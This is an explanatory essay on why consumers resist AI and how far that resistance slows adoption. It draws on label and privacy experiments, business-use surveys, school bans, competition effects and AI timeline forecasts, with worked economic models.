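Sometimes people object to the AI label more than to what the AI produces. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports that 300 people who rated medical answers without knowing the source found those from AI more trustworthy than those from doctors, even when the AI was wrong. But when Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave people identical medical advice under different labels, those who thought AI was involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

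Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) tested the AI label on consumer products in survey experiments with more than 1,000 American adults, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). Participants read descriptions of products such as televisions and vacuum cleaners, and only some participants saw AI mentioned. One comparison, with about 200 people, tested "AI-powered" against "high tech". Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that intention to buy was lower with the AI wording every time.

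Participants in these experiments did not have to buy anything. A label can also change what people expect of a product, such as by suggesting that it is complicated or needs an internet connection. A manufacturer who believes the result can call the vacuum cleaner "smart" instead. The label matters more where buyers want human work for its own sake. Kim, Shin and Shin (2026), in *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs*, trace tourists' reluctance to buy such souvenirs to doubts about their authenticity, and find that signs of verification reduce that reluctance.

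### People who know less about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used cross-country data and six further studies to show that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. In four surveys, people had expected those who knew more to be more open. The finding suggests that reluctance may not fade as people learn how AI works.

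Less knowledgeable people were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need a human mind. They did not think it was more capable, more ethical or less dangerous. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports a similar pattern across countries, with stronger aversion where education and internet use are higher.

People who are receptive to a chatbot when a researcher shows it to them may still never use one at home. In Blank and colleagues' browsing records, richer households were more likely to have visited ChatGPT, and many Americans who do not use chatbots have barely heard of them. However, the finding on receptivity does suggest that teaching people about AI could make some of them less keen, so education is an unreliable way to reduce reluctance.

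### How large a discount would offset the aversion

If people treat AI as a drawback to weigh against other things, a lower price should make up for it. David's threshold model gives a rough idea of how much lower. In that model, the odds of buying (the share who buy divided by the share who do not) rise as the price falls. If AI multiplies the odds by k, the discount that restores them is

discount = 1 − k^(1/γ)

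where γ, which measures how alike households' valuations are, was 2 in the cleaning-robot example.

The average aversion to AI that is as good as a human is d = −0.23, which gives a k of about 0.66 by the usual conversion from d to odds. If 40% of households would buy the human version of a service, about 31% would buy the AI version, and a discount of about 19% would bring them back to 40%. The larger effect in the stress assessment, a fall from 40% to 26%, gives a k of 0.53 and a discount of 27%, if people would react the same way to something they had to pay for. If buyers were less sensitive to price, with a γ of 1, the two discounts would be 34% and 47%.

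In the cleaning-robot example, the price fell at a continuous rate of 20% a year, or about 18% from one year to the next. At that rate, average aversion would delay adoption by about a year, and aversion as strong as in the stress experiment would delay it by about a year and a half. A free chatbot cannot get cheaper, so it would have to become more useful to overcome aversion.

This calculation assumes that AI puts everyone off a little. The same fall from 40% to 31% would occur if about a quarter of the would-be buyers refused AI outright and the rest did not mind it. A discount could then win over other households but not the refusers, so adoption would level off at a lower share of households. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from average effects. They would have to offer each person several prices and count how many people never switch.

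### Experiments that price privacy

Many people bought smart speakers despite their privacy worries. The best-known demonstration of this privacy paradox is *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017). It used a project that gave $100 in Bitcoin to undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 3,108 of whom took part. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses, and offered a randomly chosen half of the students a free pizza to share. Students could protect their friends by entering false addresses. Far fewer did so when offered pizza, even among those who had said they cared about privacy.

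The result may mean that people care about privacy less than they claim. But the experiment involved friends' email addresses, which are not very private, so it does not show how little students would accept for a recording of their own kitchen.

Two other results from the same experiment suggest that the students had not weighed privacy very carefully. They also chose a digital wallet for their Bitcoin, and the order of the wallets on the screen affected how much privacy they got. Reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption made them less likely to protect themselves. If small changes to a web page change people's choices this much, those choices are poor evidence of how much they value privacy.

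Another reply is that people have given up. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) surveyed 1,506 American adults, and 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. Someone who thinks companies already have the data gains nothing by refusing a pizza offered in exchange for it. This explains why a person might hand over data despite disliking it, but it makes little difference to adoption, because a resigned customer still buys the smart speaker.

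Many people refuse when refusing is easy and free. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and most users declined.

In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers one of two gift cards and let them swap. One card was worth $10 and anonymous, while the other was worth $12 but linked purchases to the shopper's name. Of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it, giving up $2 for privacy. Only 10% of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. Shoppers were therefore more likely to give up $2 for privacy if they already had it.

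Most connected devices have the less private option as the default, and owners have to search the settings or pay more to change it. The 10% is therefore the better guide to how many buyers will seek out a more private product. If a law or a company made privacy the default, the 52% would be a better guide to how many would keep it.

Clear information has some effect on real purchases. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman, Cranor and Acquisti (2011) had people shop online with their own credit cards. When search results showed how well each shop protected privacy, people paid about 60 cents more for a $15 item from a more protective shop. A less protective shop could have offset that with a 4% discount. With the gift cards, the extra $2 for giving up anonymity was 17% of the larger card's value. Nine in ten people who started with the larger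 card accepted that trade, but only half of those who started without it did.

### Minutes in a laboratory and years at home

Participants in most of these experiments lived with their choice for less than an hour. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in a model after seeing at most 15 forecasts. The owner of a home robot that does three chores a day would have about 90 chances a month to see it fail. If each failure reduces the owner's trust, even a willing buyer could give up on the robot in the first weeks. But owners also learn which jobs a machine does well and, unlike the participants, can stop giving it the others.

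Harm from lost privacy also takes longer to appear than an experiment lasts. A shopper who reveals their name for $2 sees no harm that day, while the owner of a camera-equipped robot may first be harmed years later, when pictures of the bathroom leak. But the tiny rewards in the laboratory may have exaggerated reluctance, because giving up 40 cents to avoid an algorithm is much easier than giving up six hours of help a week.

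The participants were also unlike the people who use AI least. Their average age in *Not all AI is created equal* was 34, and many were students or people who take online surveys for money. Aversion did not vary with the average age of a study's participants, but there were so few pensioners that this comparison could easily miss a difference among older people.

A better test would put working robots in randomly chosen homes for a year, free, and then offer each household cash to give its robot back. The lowest sum a household accepted would measure how much it valued the robot after living with its mistakes and its camera. Households that returned the robot for nothing, even though it worked well, would be the clearest cases of reluctance.

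## Where AI reaches people without their choosing it

A household can return a robot or avoid chatbots, but it has much less say over whether its bank, phone company or children's school uses AI. Forecasts based only on what households buy can therefore miss much of the change in daily life. AI reaches people by four main routes, which differ in who makes the decision.

| Route | Current example | Who decides | What a reluctant person can do |
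| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products a household must buy | Smart speakers, home robots | The household | Not buy them |
| Features switched on by default | AI summaries in Google Search | The software company | Ignore them or change products |
| Services in which AI replaces a person | Customer service chatbots | The company selling the service | Wait longer, pay more or go elsewhere |
| Work out of the customer's sight | AI bookkeeping at a furniture shop | The business | Very little, since customers rarely know |

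Reluctance has the most effect on products that enter a home only if someone buys them. Only about a third of American adults have a smart speaker, and Pew Research Center found that even fewer have a doorbell or thermostat with AI features.

When AI is a default feature, avoiding it takes effort. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, gives the examples of Google Search, the design tool Canva, PowerPoint and the predictive text in some email programs. Few people will go out of their way to avoid these features if they behave like the shoppers in the gift card experiment, who mostly kept whichever card they started with. Surveys may also miss this use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that people who report their own AI use may leave out AI built into other tools.

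Customer service still offers some choice. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) surveyed 400 people about a recent episode with a chatbot or a human agent. Chatbots were quicker to reach but resolved fewer requests. Someone who waits for a human agent because chatbots resolve fewer requests is judging performance, and a company can change that choice by making the wait longer or shorter.

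Customers have almost no say over how businesses use AI in work that customers never see. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax and QuickBooks, said in its *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) that over 75% of the businesses using its Enterprise Suite use its AI agents every month, for jobs such as keeping their books up to date. Someone who buys a sofa from one of these businesses never sees the agent that records the payment. An insurer can also use AI to sort claims, and a customer whose claim is denied may not know that AI was involved.

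### Business and workplace use

Most American businesses do not report using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) says that between 17% and 20% reported using it from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

The percentage of firms that use AI counts a corner shop and a national bank equally, so it understates how many people deal with a business that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, but these firms had 32% of all employees.

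Older figures are lower partly because the Census Bureau asked a narrower question. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a firm that used AI only for advertising could have answered no.

Surveys of workers find more AI use than surveys of firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. If the surveys are comparable, at least 9% of workers were using it at firms that reported no AI use. Some may have used their own chatbot accounts without telling anyone. So a customer can receive a letter written with AI from a company that has never decided to use it.

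The share using AI daily for work also rose, from 15% in April 2025 to 23% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The share who never used it for work fell from 58% to 45%.

Generative AI use is still far from universal within most jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 13,900 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation and reported which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. The share of workers using it exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations, but exceeded 70% in only one out of six. The share did not exceed 70% for any single task.

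AI use was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people. For now, then, customers are more likely to get something a worker prepared with AI than to have AI cut their hair or care for a parent.

Using AI at work can also make people less reluctant to use it at home. Bick and colleagues found that people whose jobs made them more likely to use AI, for reasons that seem unrelated to their own enthusiasm, were also more likely to use it outside work. They suggest that learning to use AI takes some effort at first, but that people then find other uses for it. Someone who would never have tried a chatbot at home may learn to use one because an employer expects it, and then start asking it personal questions, such as what might be causing a rash.

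### How competition weakens refusal

If AI makes a service cheaper to provide and companies compete on price, the AI version gets cheaper while the human version costs as much as before, and customers who want a person have to pay the difference. Some companies already charge separately for human help. Lahey (2021), writing for the customer service software company Zendesk, describes being told that the phone company Verizon would charge $7 if a human agent handled a bill payment.

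Tax preparation gives some evidence of how many people will pay for human help. Intuit sells software for people who do their own taxes, and a more expensive service, TurboTax Live, in which a human expert helps with the return or prepares it. The number of Live customers grew by 38% in the year to July 2026, and Pulse 2.0's *Intuit* reports that Live brought in 53% of TurboTax revenue. Live's share of customers must be smaller, because each one pays more. Live customers are about 36% of the total if they pay twice as much on average as the others, 27% if they pay three times as much, and 22% if they pay four times as much.

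Most of these people are probably paying for expertise and for someone to take responsibility for the return, rather than to avoid AI. Intuit's experts use AI themselves. Over three-quarters of the new Live customers had previously used Intuit's ordinary software. Intuit lost other customers to cheaper rivals, and it says price is now the main reason people leave TurboTax.

Suppose a phone company's customers each call it six times a year. A call costs the company $7 if a person answers and $1 if AI does. The $7 is Verizon's fee, which may differ from its cost, and the other figures are invented. When people answer every call, each customer's bill includes $42 a year for customer service. Once rivals switch to AI, the cheapest companies need to charge only $6, so a customer who insists on a person pays $36 a year more.

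If 27% of customers would pay that much for a person, as in the middle estimate for tax, the other 73% will talk to AI, though many of them may have preferred a person at the same price.

The price gap can then widen. Suppose $2 of the $7 pays for things like training and night shifts, which cost the company the same however many people call. With only 27% of the calls left, these costs rise from $2 to $7.41 a call, which brings the total for a human-answered call to $12.41. The extra charge for a person rises from $36 to about $68 a year, and more customers stop paying it.

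The 27% is probably too high for a phone company, since a mistake on a tax return can cost far more than a badly handled call. But competition does not always work this way. A company with few rivals might keep the savings instead of cutting prices, and another might keep its staff to attract customers who are tired of chatbots.

People's opinions of AI-made work can be a poor guide to what they will spend. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that AI had. Those who thought AI had written it rated it lower, but they were willing to pay as much money, and do as much work, to read the ending. Stuff reported that almost 40% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story.

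Original art may be different, because buyers often care who made it. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. People generally could not tell the two kinds apart. The researchers suggest that human artists may be able to keep their prices if they clearly distinguish their work from AI's, which makes labels important.

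Human service can also become a status symbol. *Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) reports three experiments with airline and bank customers in which gold and platinum members reacted worse to chatbots than basic customers did, even when the chatbot got them the same result. Several airlines and hotels already list 24-hour human support among the benefits for their best customers, according to NHH, a Norwegian business school. If this spreads, people will have to use AI unless they can afford to avoid it.

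### Companies that brought staff back

Customers who dislike a chatbot can still cost a company money, and some companies have reversed job cuts. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later it was recruiting people again, and its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot. The staff union said calls had been increasing and managers had been answering phones.

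Both reversals had more to do with poor service than with dislike of AI itself. Klarna also kept its assistant and added people for customers who wanted them. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so companies that try again with better AI may not have to reverse their cuts.

### Why AT&T took decades to replace its operators

Businesses can be slow to automate even when customers have little power to stop them. Almon Strowger invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator in 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. Dial service had reached 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and AT&T replaced the last manual exchange in 1978.

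In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) attribute the early delay in automating telephone exchanges partly to immature technology and partly to the way AT&T had organised its business around operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and prices on the assumption that an operator would answer.

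Even telephone numbers had to change. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. A dial with only numbers could not handle the names, so AT&T put letters next to the numbers to let callers dial the start of the exchange's name.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company might reject a machine that does its own job well. The company carries out several activities, and one shared task, such as connecting calls, is part of all of them. The cost of activity i is

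g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β × [γ₀ = γᵢ]

Here γ₀ is 1 if a machine does the shared task and 0 if a person does, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating both tasks saves α. The bracket equals 1 when both tasks use the same method and 0 otherwise, so β is the benefit of the tasks fitting together.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 when people do everything. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, because the company loses more from the mismatch than it gains from the machine. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but the company must then pay to change all of its activities. Similarly, an insurer whose AI reads a claim in seconds gains little if a manager still takes a week to sign off on the payment.

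The later delay had more to do with the size of local markets. A system with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections, so operators struggled in big cities and machines saved a lot of work there. In a small town, a few operators could handle the calls. Dial service therefore spread as the machines improved and the towns grew.

Customers were a smaller obstacle. Some people resented having to dial their own calls, and AT&T taught them how with advertisements and demonstrations. But in most cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, the whole population switched to dialing at once. By 1932 AT&T served nearly 80% of American telephones, so few unhappy callers could have moved to a rival that still had operators. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch cut the number of operators by nearly half.

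AI may spread through businesses faster than dial telephones did, because a worker can start using a chatbot without anyone rewiring the building. Replacing a whole department with AI is more like AT&T's conversion to dial. Only about a fifth of American firms report using AI, but this is poor evidence of consumer reluctance because many firms may still be working out how to fit it into their business.

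### School bans and other collective limits

People who cannot refuse AI as customers can still ask a government or school board to restrict it. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI within hours of each other.

New York City banned students from preschool, which starts at age two, through eighth grade from using generative AI at school during the 2026–27 school year. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, and some students are exempt, including those who need AI because of a disability. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in supervised trials.

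The Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI for students of all ages on the laptops and tablets it gives them, affecting an estimated 378,000 students. Students aged 13 and over could previously use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the decision surprised members of the elected school board, who had set up a committee to recommend a policy by the following year.

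Parents could hardly have achieved this by changing what they bought, because school districts choose the software. A family that avoids AI at home cannot stop other students from using it for homework, and its own child may get lower marks as a result. Parents who would happily give up AI if everyone else did might therefore let their child use it.

A fairly small group can also affect many students. In New York, parents delivered a petition for a two-year ban with more than 2,200 signatures, according to Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. That is about one signature for every 270 students the eventual ban covered. The campaign had wider political support, with 29 of the 51 City Council members asking the mayor to pause AI use in schools, ArcaMax reports. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year ban, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes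 to the classroom* (2026).

School bans on AI are much weaker against AI that is on by default. Google's Gemini can appear when students search on school laptops. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in search results, but as Klein points out, it is hard to "unsee" an answer. Its block also doesn't apply to students' own phones and computers unless they sign in with a school account, so many will still do their homework with ChatGPT.

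In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy and barred therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work.

Consumer reluctance would probably not have kept AI therapy off the market. Most Americans told YouGov they would not consider it, but nearly a quarter had tried it or would, which is enough potential customers to support a business. The law takes the service away from them as well as from people who would never have used it. People can still talk to an ordinary chatbot about personal problems such as a divorce.

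### Public opinion and national limits

Many more Americans want AI to slow down than have stopped using it. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. Since about half of adults use chatbots, some of the 64% must use them too. Their use is consistent with their view, because one person giving up ChatGPT does not slow AI down, though a law might.

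The poll took place about three weeks after the school bans, so it cannot have prompted them. But Pew had already found in February that most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and that mood probably made the bans easier for politicians to support. Parents' concern about technology in schools was the more direct cause.

Nationally, opinion has had less effect. About eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share say the same about protecting workers. But President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Although 67% of adults disapprove of how he is handling AI, 39% trust neither party to handle it well, so many voters see no obvious alternative.

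So far, public concern has led to limits mainly where a local or state government could act alone and most adults lost little. Limits on work that customers never see would be harder to win, because they could raise costs for businesses and prices for everyone. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Shoppers who sympathise with him could not easily boycott those trucks, because supermarkets don't label food by whether a person drove the truck that delivered it.

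## Forecasts of disruption and what they assume about adoption

Consumer reluctance plays little part in the best-known forecasts of how soon AI will disrupt the economy, whether the forecasters expect disruption within a few years or over several decades. They disagree mostly about whether more capable AI can overcome the other things that slow adoption, such as safety rules and companies' old ways of working.

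### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving. They argue that AI helps or harms people only when someone uses it, and that several slow steps separate a better model from widespread use.

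The examples in this table come from slides by Narayanan. The last column shows where consumer reluctance could matter.

| Step | Example | What limits its speed | Role for consumer reluctance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New methods | Large language models | Chips, cost, researchers crowding into popular ideas | Almost none |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, costly mistakes, know-how that nobody has written down | People may withhold their data |
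| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Habits and the time it takes to learn | People may refuse to use it |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Company structures, laws, social norms | Voters may demand restrictions |

Safety concerns slow the move from a new AI method to a product most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways their testers miss. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in tests by its maker, Epic, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on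 doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

Their main example of slow adaptation is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with a motor and leaving everything else in place. The large gains came after they rearranged factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

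Habits slow down individuals as well. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that less than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, on any given day almost a year after their release. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Most users had probably never opened the model menu, and few can have been avoiding the thinking models out of distrust, since they were already using ChatGPT.

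Narayanan and Kapoor mention reluctance only briefly. They note that people and organisations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, and that people often decide against using AI for reasons that "might be rational or irrational". They would presumably expect the transformation to take decades even if everyone became enthusiastic about AI tomorrow, because hospitals would still have to test their software and companies would have to reorganise.

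### Why adoption might be faster this time

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI another technology like electricity or the internet. The early part of an adoption S-curve looks much the same whether adoption goes on to take five years or fifty, so slow effects at the start do not prove that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies.

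Unlike electricity, AI can help people adopt it. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old database and teach the staff to use the result. At present, much of this work still needs people. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations, and it can hire only so many. If agents could do the same job, thousands of companies could adapt at once.

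This reply is more convincing about technical obstacles and the effort of learning than about decisions that other people have to make. AI can draft a new hospital procedure in minutes, but the hospital's lawyers, doctors and insurers still have to accept it. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious and better equipment has existed for decades.

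New firms can avoid much of this problem because they have no old way of working to change. In the example based on Feigenbaum and Gross's model, full automation cut an activity's cost from 0.85 to 0.65, but an established company also had to pay for the conversion. A company that starts with machines pays only the 0.65. If it can undercut its rivals, they have to convert or lose customers, even if their managers are attached to the old system.

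New firms take time to grow. One that began with 1% of a market and doubled its share every year would need between five and six years to reach half. It would also need licences and, in many industries, buildings and equipment. Consumer reluctance matters more when AI spreads through new firms than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests, because a new firm has to persuade people to switch. An established insurer that automates its claims department keeps its existing customers, most of whom will not notice the change.

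The deepest disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which develops still better AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay barely mentions it. They answered that the limits they describe lie outside the AI, so a better design would not remove them. They also thought that AI researchers were nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement, but conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

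Some of their expectations about capability already look too low. They predicted that AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof without waiting for customers or regulators, so these results are weaker evidence of how soon AI will run an insurance company. Their argument about adoption has held up better, and it does not depend on how capable AI eventually becomes.

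### From *AI 2027* to the November 2026 update

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known case for fast disruption, describes a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that the effects of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people's general abilities, but their median estimates were later because their distributions had a long tail of slower outcomes.

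At first, AI progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario described. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had meanwhile been moving its forecasts earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

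The largest revision came in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather have on its own than the best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

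Their main new evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR combined the models' results on many tests into one score. That score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

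METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. They had considered a speed-up that large by November very unlikely, and even Kokotajlo's model put the chance below 4%. The 80% guess is the weakest part of the estimate, because although METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

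Several other methods give similar dates. Extending the recent trend in the models' judgement about which experiments to run gives the second half of 2027, and so does extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. Extending the trend in employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods rely on much of the same evidence from the same few companies, so they could all be wrong together.

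### What fast forecasts assume about consumers

Lifland and colleagues assume very little about consumers. Their definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on what one AI company would choose for its own research. The forecast for white-collar work is also about capability, so it could come true even if most offices didn't use the AI that could do their work. Both forecasts could therefore come true in 2027 even if no more households started using chatbots.

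AI research can speed up in this way because the company that develops the model is also its first user. Its researchers ask the model to write code, propose experiments and analyse the results. If that helps them build a better model, they use the better model for the next round. They do not have to persuade a customer, and mistakes mostly waste computing time. They also work with software, which is much faster to change than a hospital or a kitchen.

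Customers still matter to AI development because their spending helps pay for the computers it requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI company revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers to their forecasting methods. If most households and businesses refused to pay for AI, investors would eventually stop funding larger data centres.

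Investment in AI currently far exceeds revenue. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year. Other companies also earn money from AI, and some of the data centres do other work, but the gap is wide enough to show that investors are counting on future customers as well as present ones. Consumer reluctance could therefore slow research by discouraging investors, perhaps years after people started refusing to use AI.

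The public could slow research more directly by persuading governments to restrict it, and the November forecast explicitly excludes a large deliberate slowdown. But *AI 2027* also predicts effects greater than the Industrial Revolution's, and those effects require adoption outside AI companies, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply in full to that prediction.

### Adoption in a growth model

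*GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is a mathematical model of how AI research affects the wider economy. It has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second calculates what share of work tasks AI can do with that compute, and how much of each task it can supply. The third calculates how automation changes output. Some of the extra output is then invested in more compute, which automates more tasks.

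Several frictions slow this loop:

- Building computing capacity or other equipment quickly costs more than building it slowly.
- Investors may be unsure how much compute automation needs, and spend less until they find out. Users of the model can switch this on or off.
- Tasks that AI cannot do yet hold back the rest, as can land and other resources that nobody can make more of.
- Displaced workers either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force for good. Users choose one of these extremes.

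In *GATE*, an imaginary planner makes every investment decision to give a single representative household the highest consumption over time, and no household refuses AI. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out differences between people's preferences and treats demand simply. Users can raise the compute required for full automation, but this delays automation for everyone rather than letting customers' preferences keep some work human.

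A forecast from *GATE* can overstate the speed of change if people refuse many AI-made services. The size of the error depends on how easily the rest of the economy can grow while people keep doing that work.

### If 15% of work stays human

Suppose customers' refusal of AI keeps 15% of the economy's work human, while AI makes workers in the other 85% ten times as productive. The 15% figure is invented and probably too high for now, because customers never see most work. Suppose also that people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, as a restaurant meal needs both a cooked dish and someone to serve it.

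One unit of output used to take one unit of labour. It now takes 0.15 units for the human part and 0.85 ÷ 10 = 0.085 for the rest, or 0.235 in total. The same workforce can therefore produce

1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.085) = 4.3

times as much as before. Output does not rise tenfold, because human work has become the bottleneck. Even if AI did the other 85% with no labour at all, output could rise to only 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 times its old level.

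The limit loosens when people can buy more of whatever gets cheaper. In the example, an hour of human work becomes ten times as expensive relative to AI-made goods. If an hour with a human tutor and a pair of shoes each cost $50 beforehand, the hour would now cost as much as ten pairs of shoes, and some people would take fewer lessons and buy more of other things. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of human work reduces the amount people buy, relative to other goods, by about 5%. Output then rises by a factor of

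[0.15 + 0.85 × 10^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes 10^0.85. The table assumes that workers can move freely between the two kinds of work.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in output | Highest possible rise | Share of workers in human-only work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 4.3 times | 6.7 times | 64% |
| 0.5 | 5.7 times | 44 times | 36% |
| 1 | 7.1 times | No limit | 15% |
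| 2 | 8.7 times | No limit | 2% |

If AI improves tenfold, substitution changes the result by a factor of about two. Substitution matters far more if AI keeps improving, because refusal no longer limits output when σ is 1 or above. Users of *GATE* can make a similar choice by setting how strongly AI and human work depend on each other.

The price gap could also persuade some consumers to accept AI. If half of the refused work went to AI, people would still do only 7.5% of all work. With fixed proportions, output would then rise to 6.0 times its starting level instead of 4.3, and the limit would double to 13.3 times.

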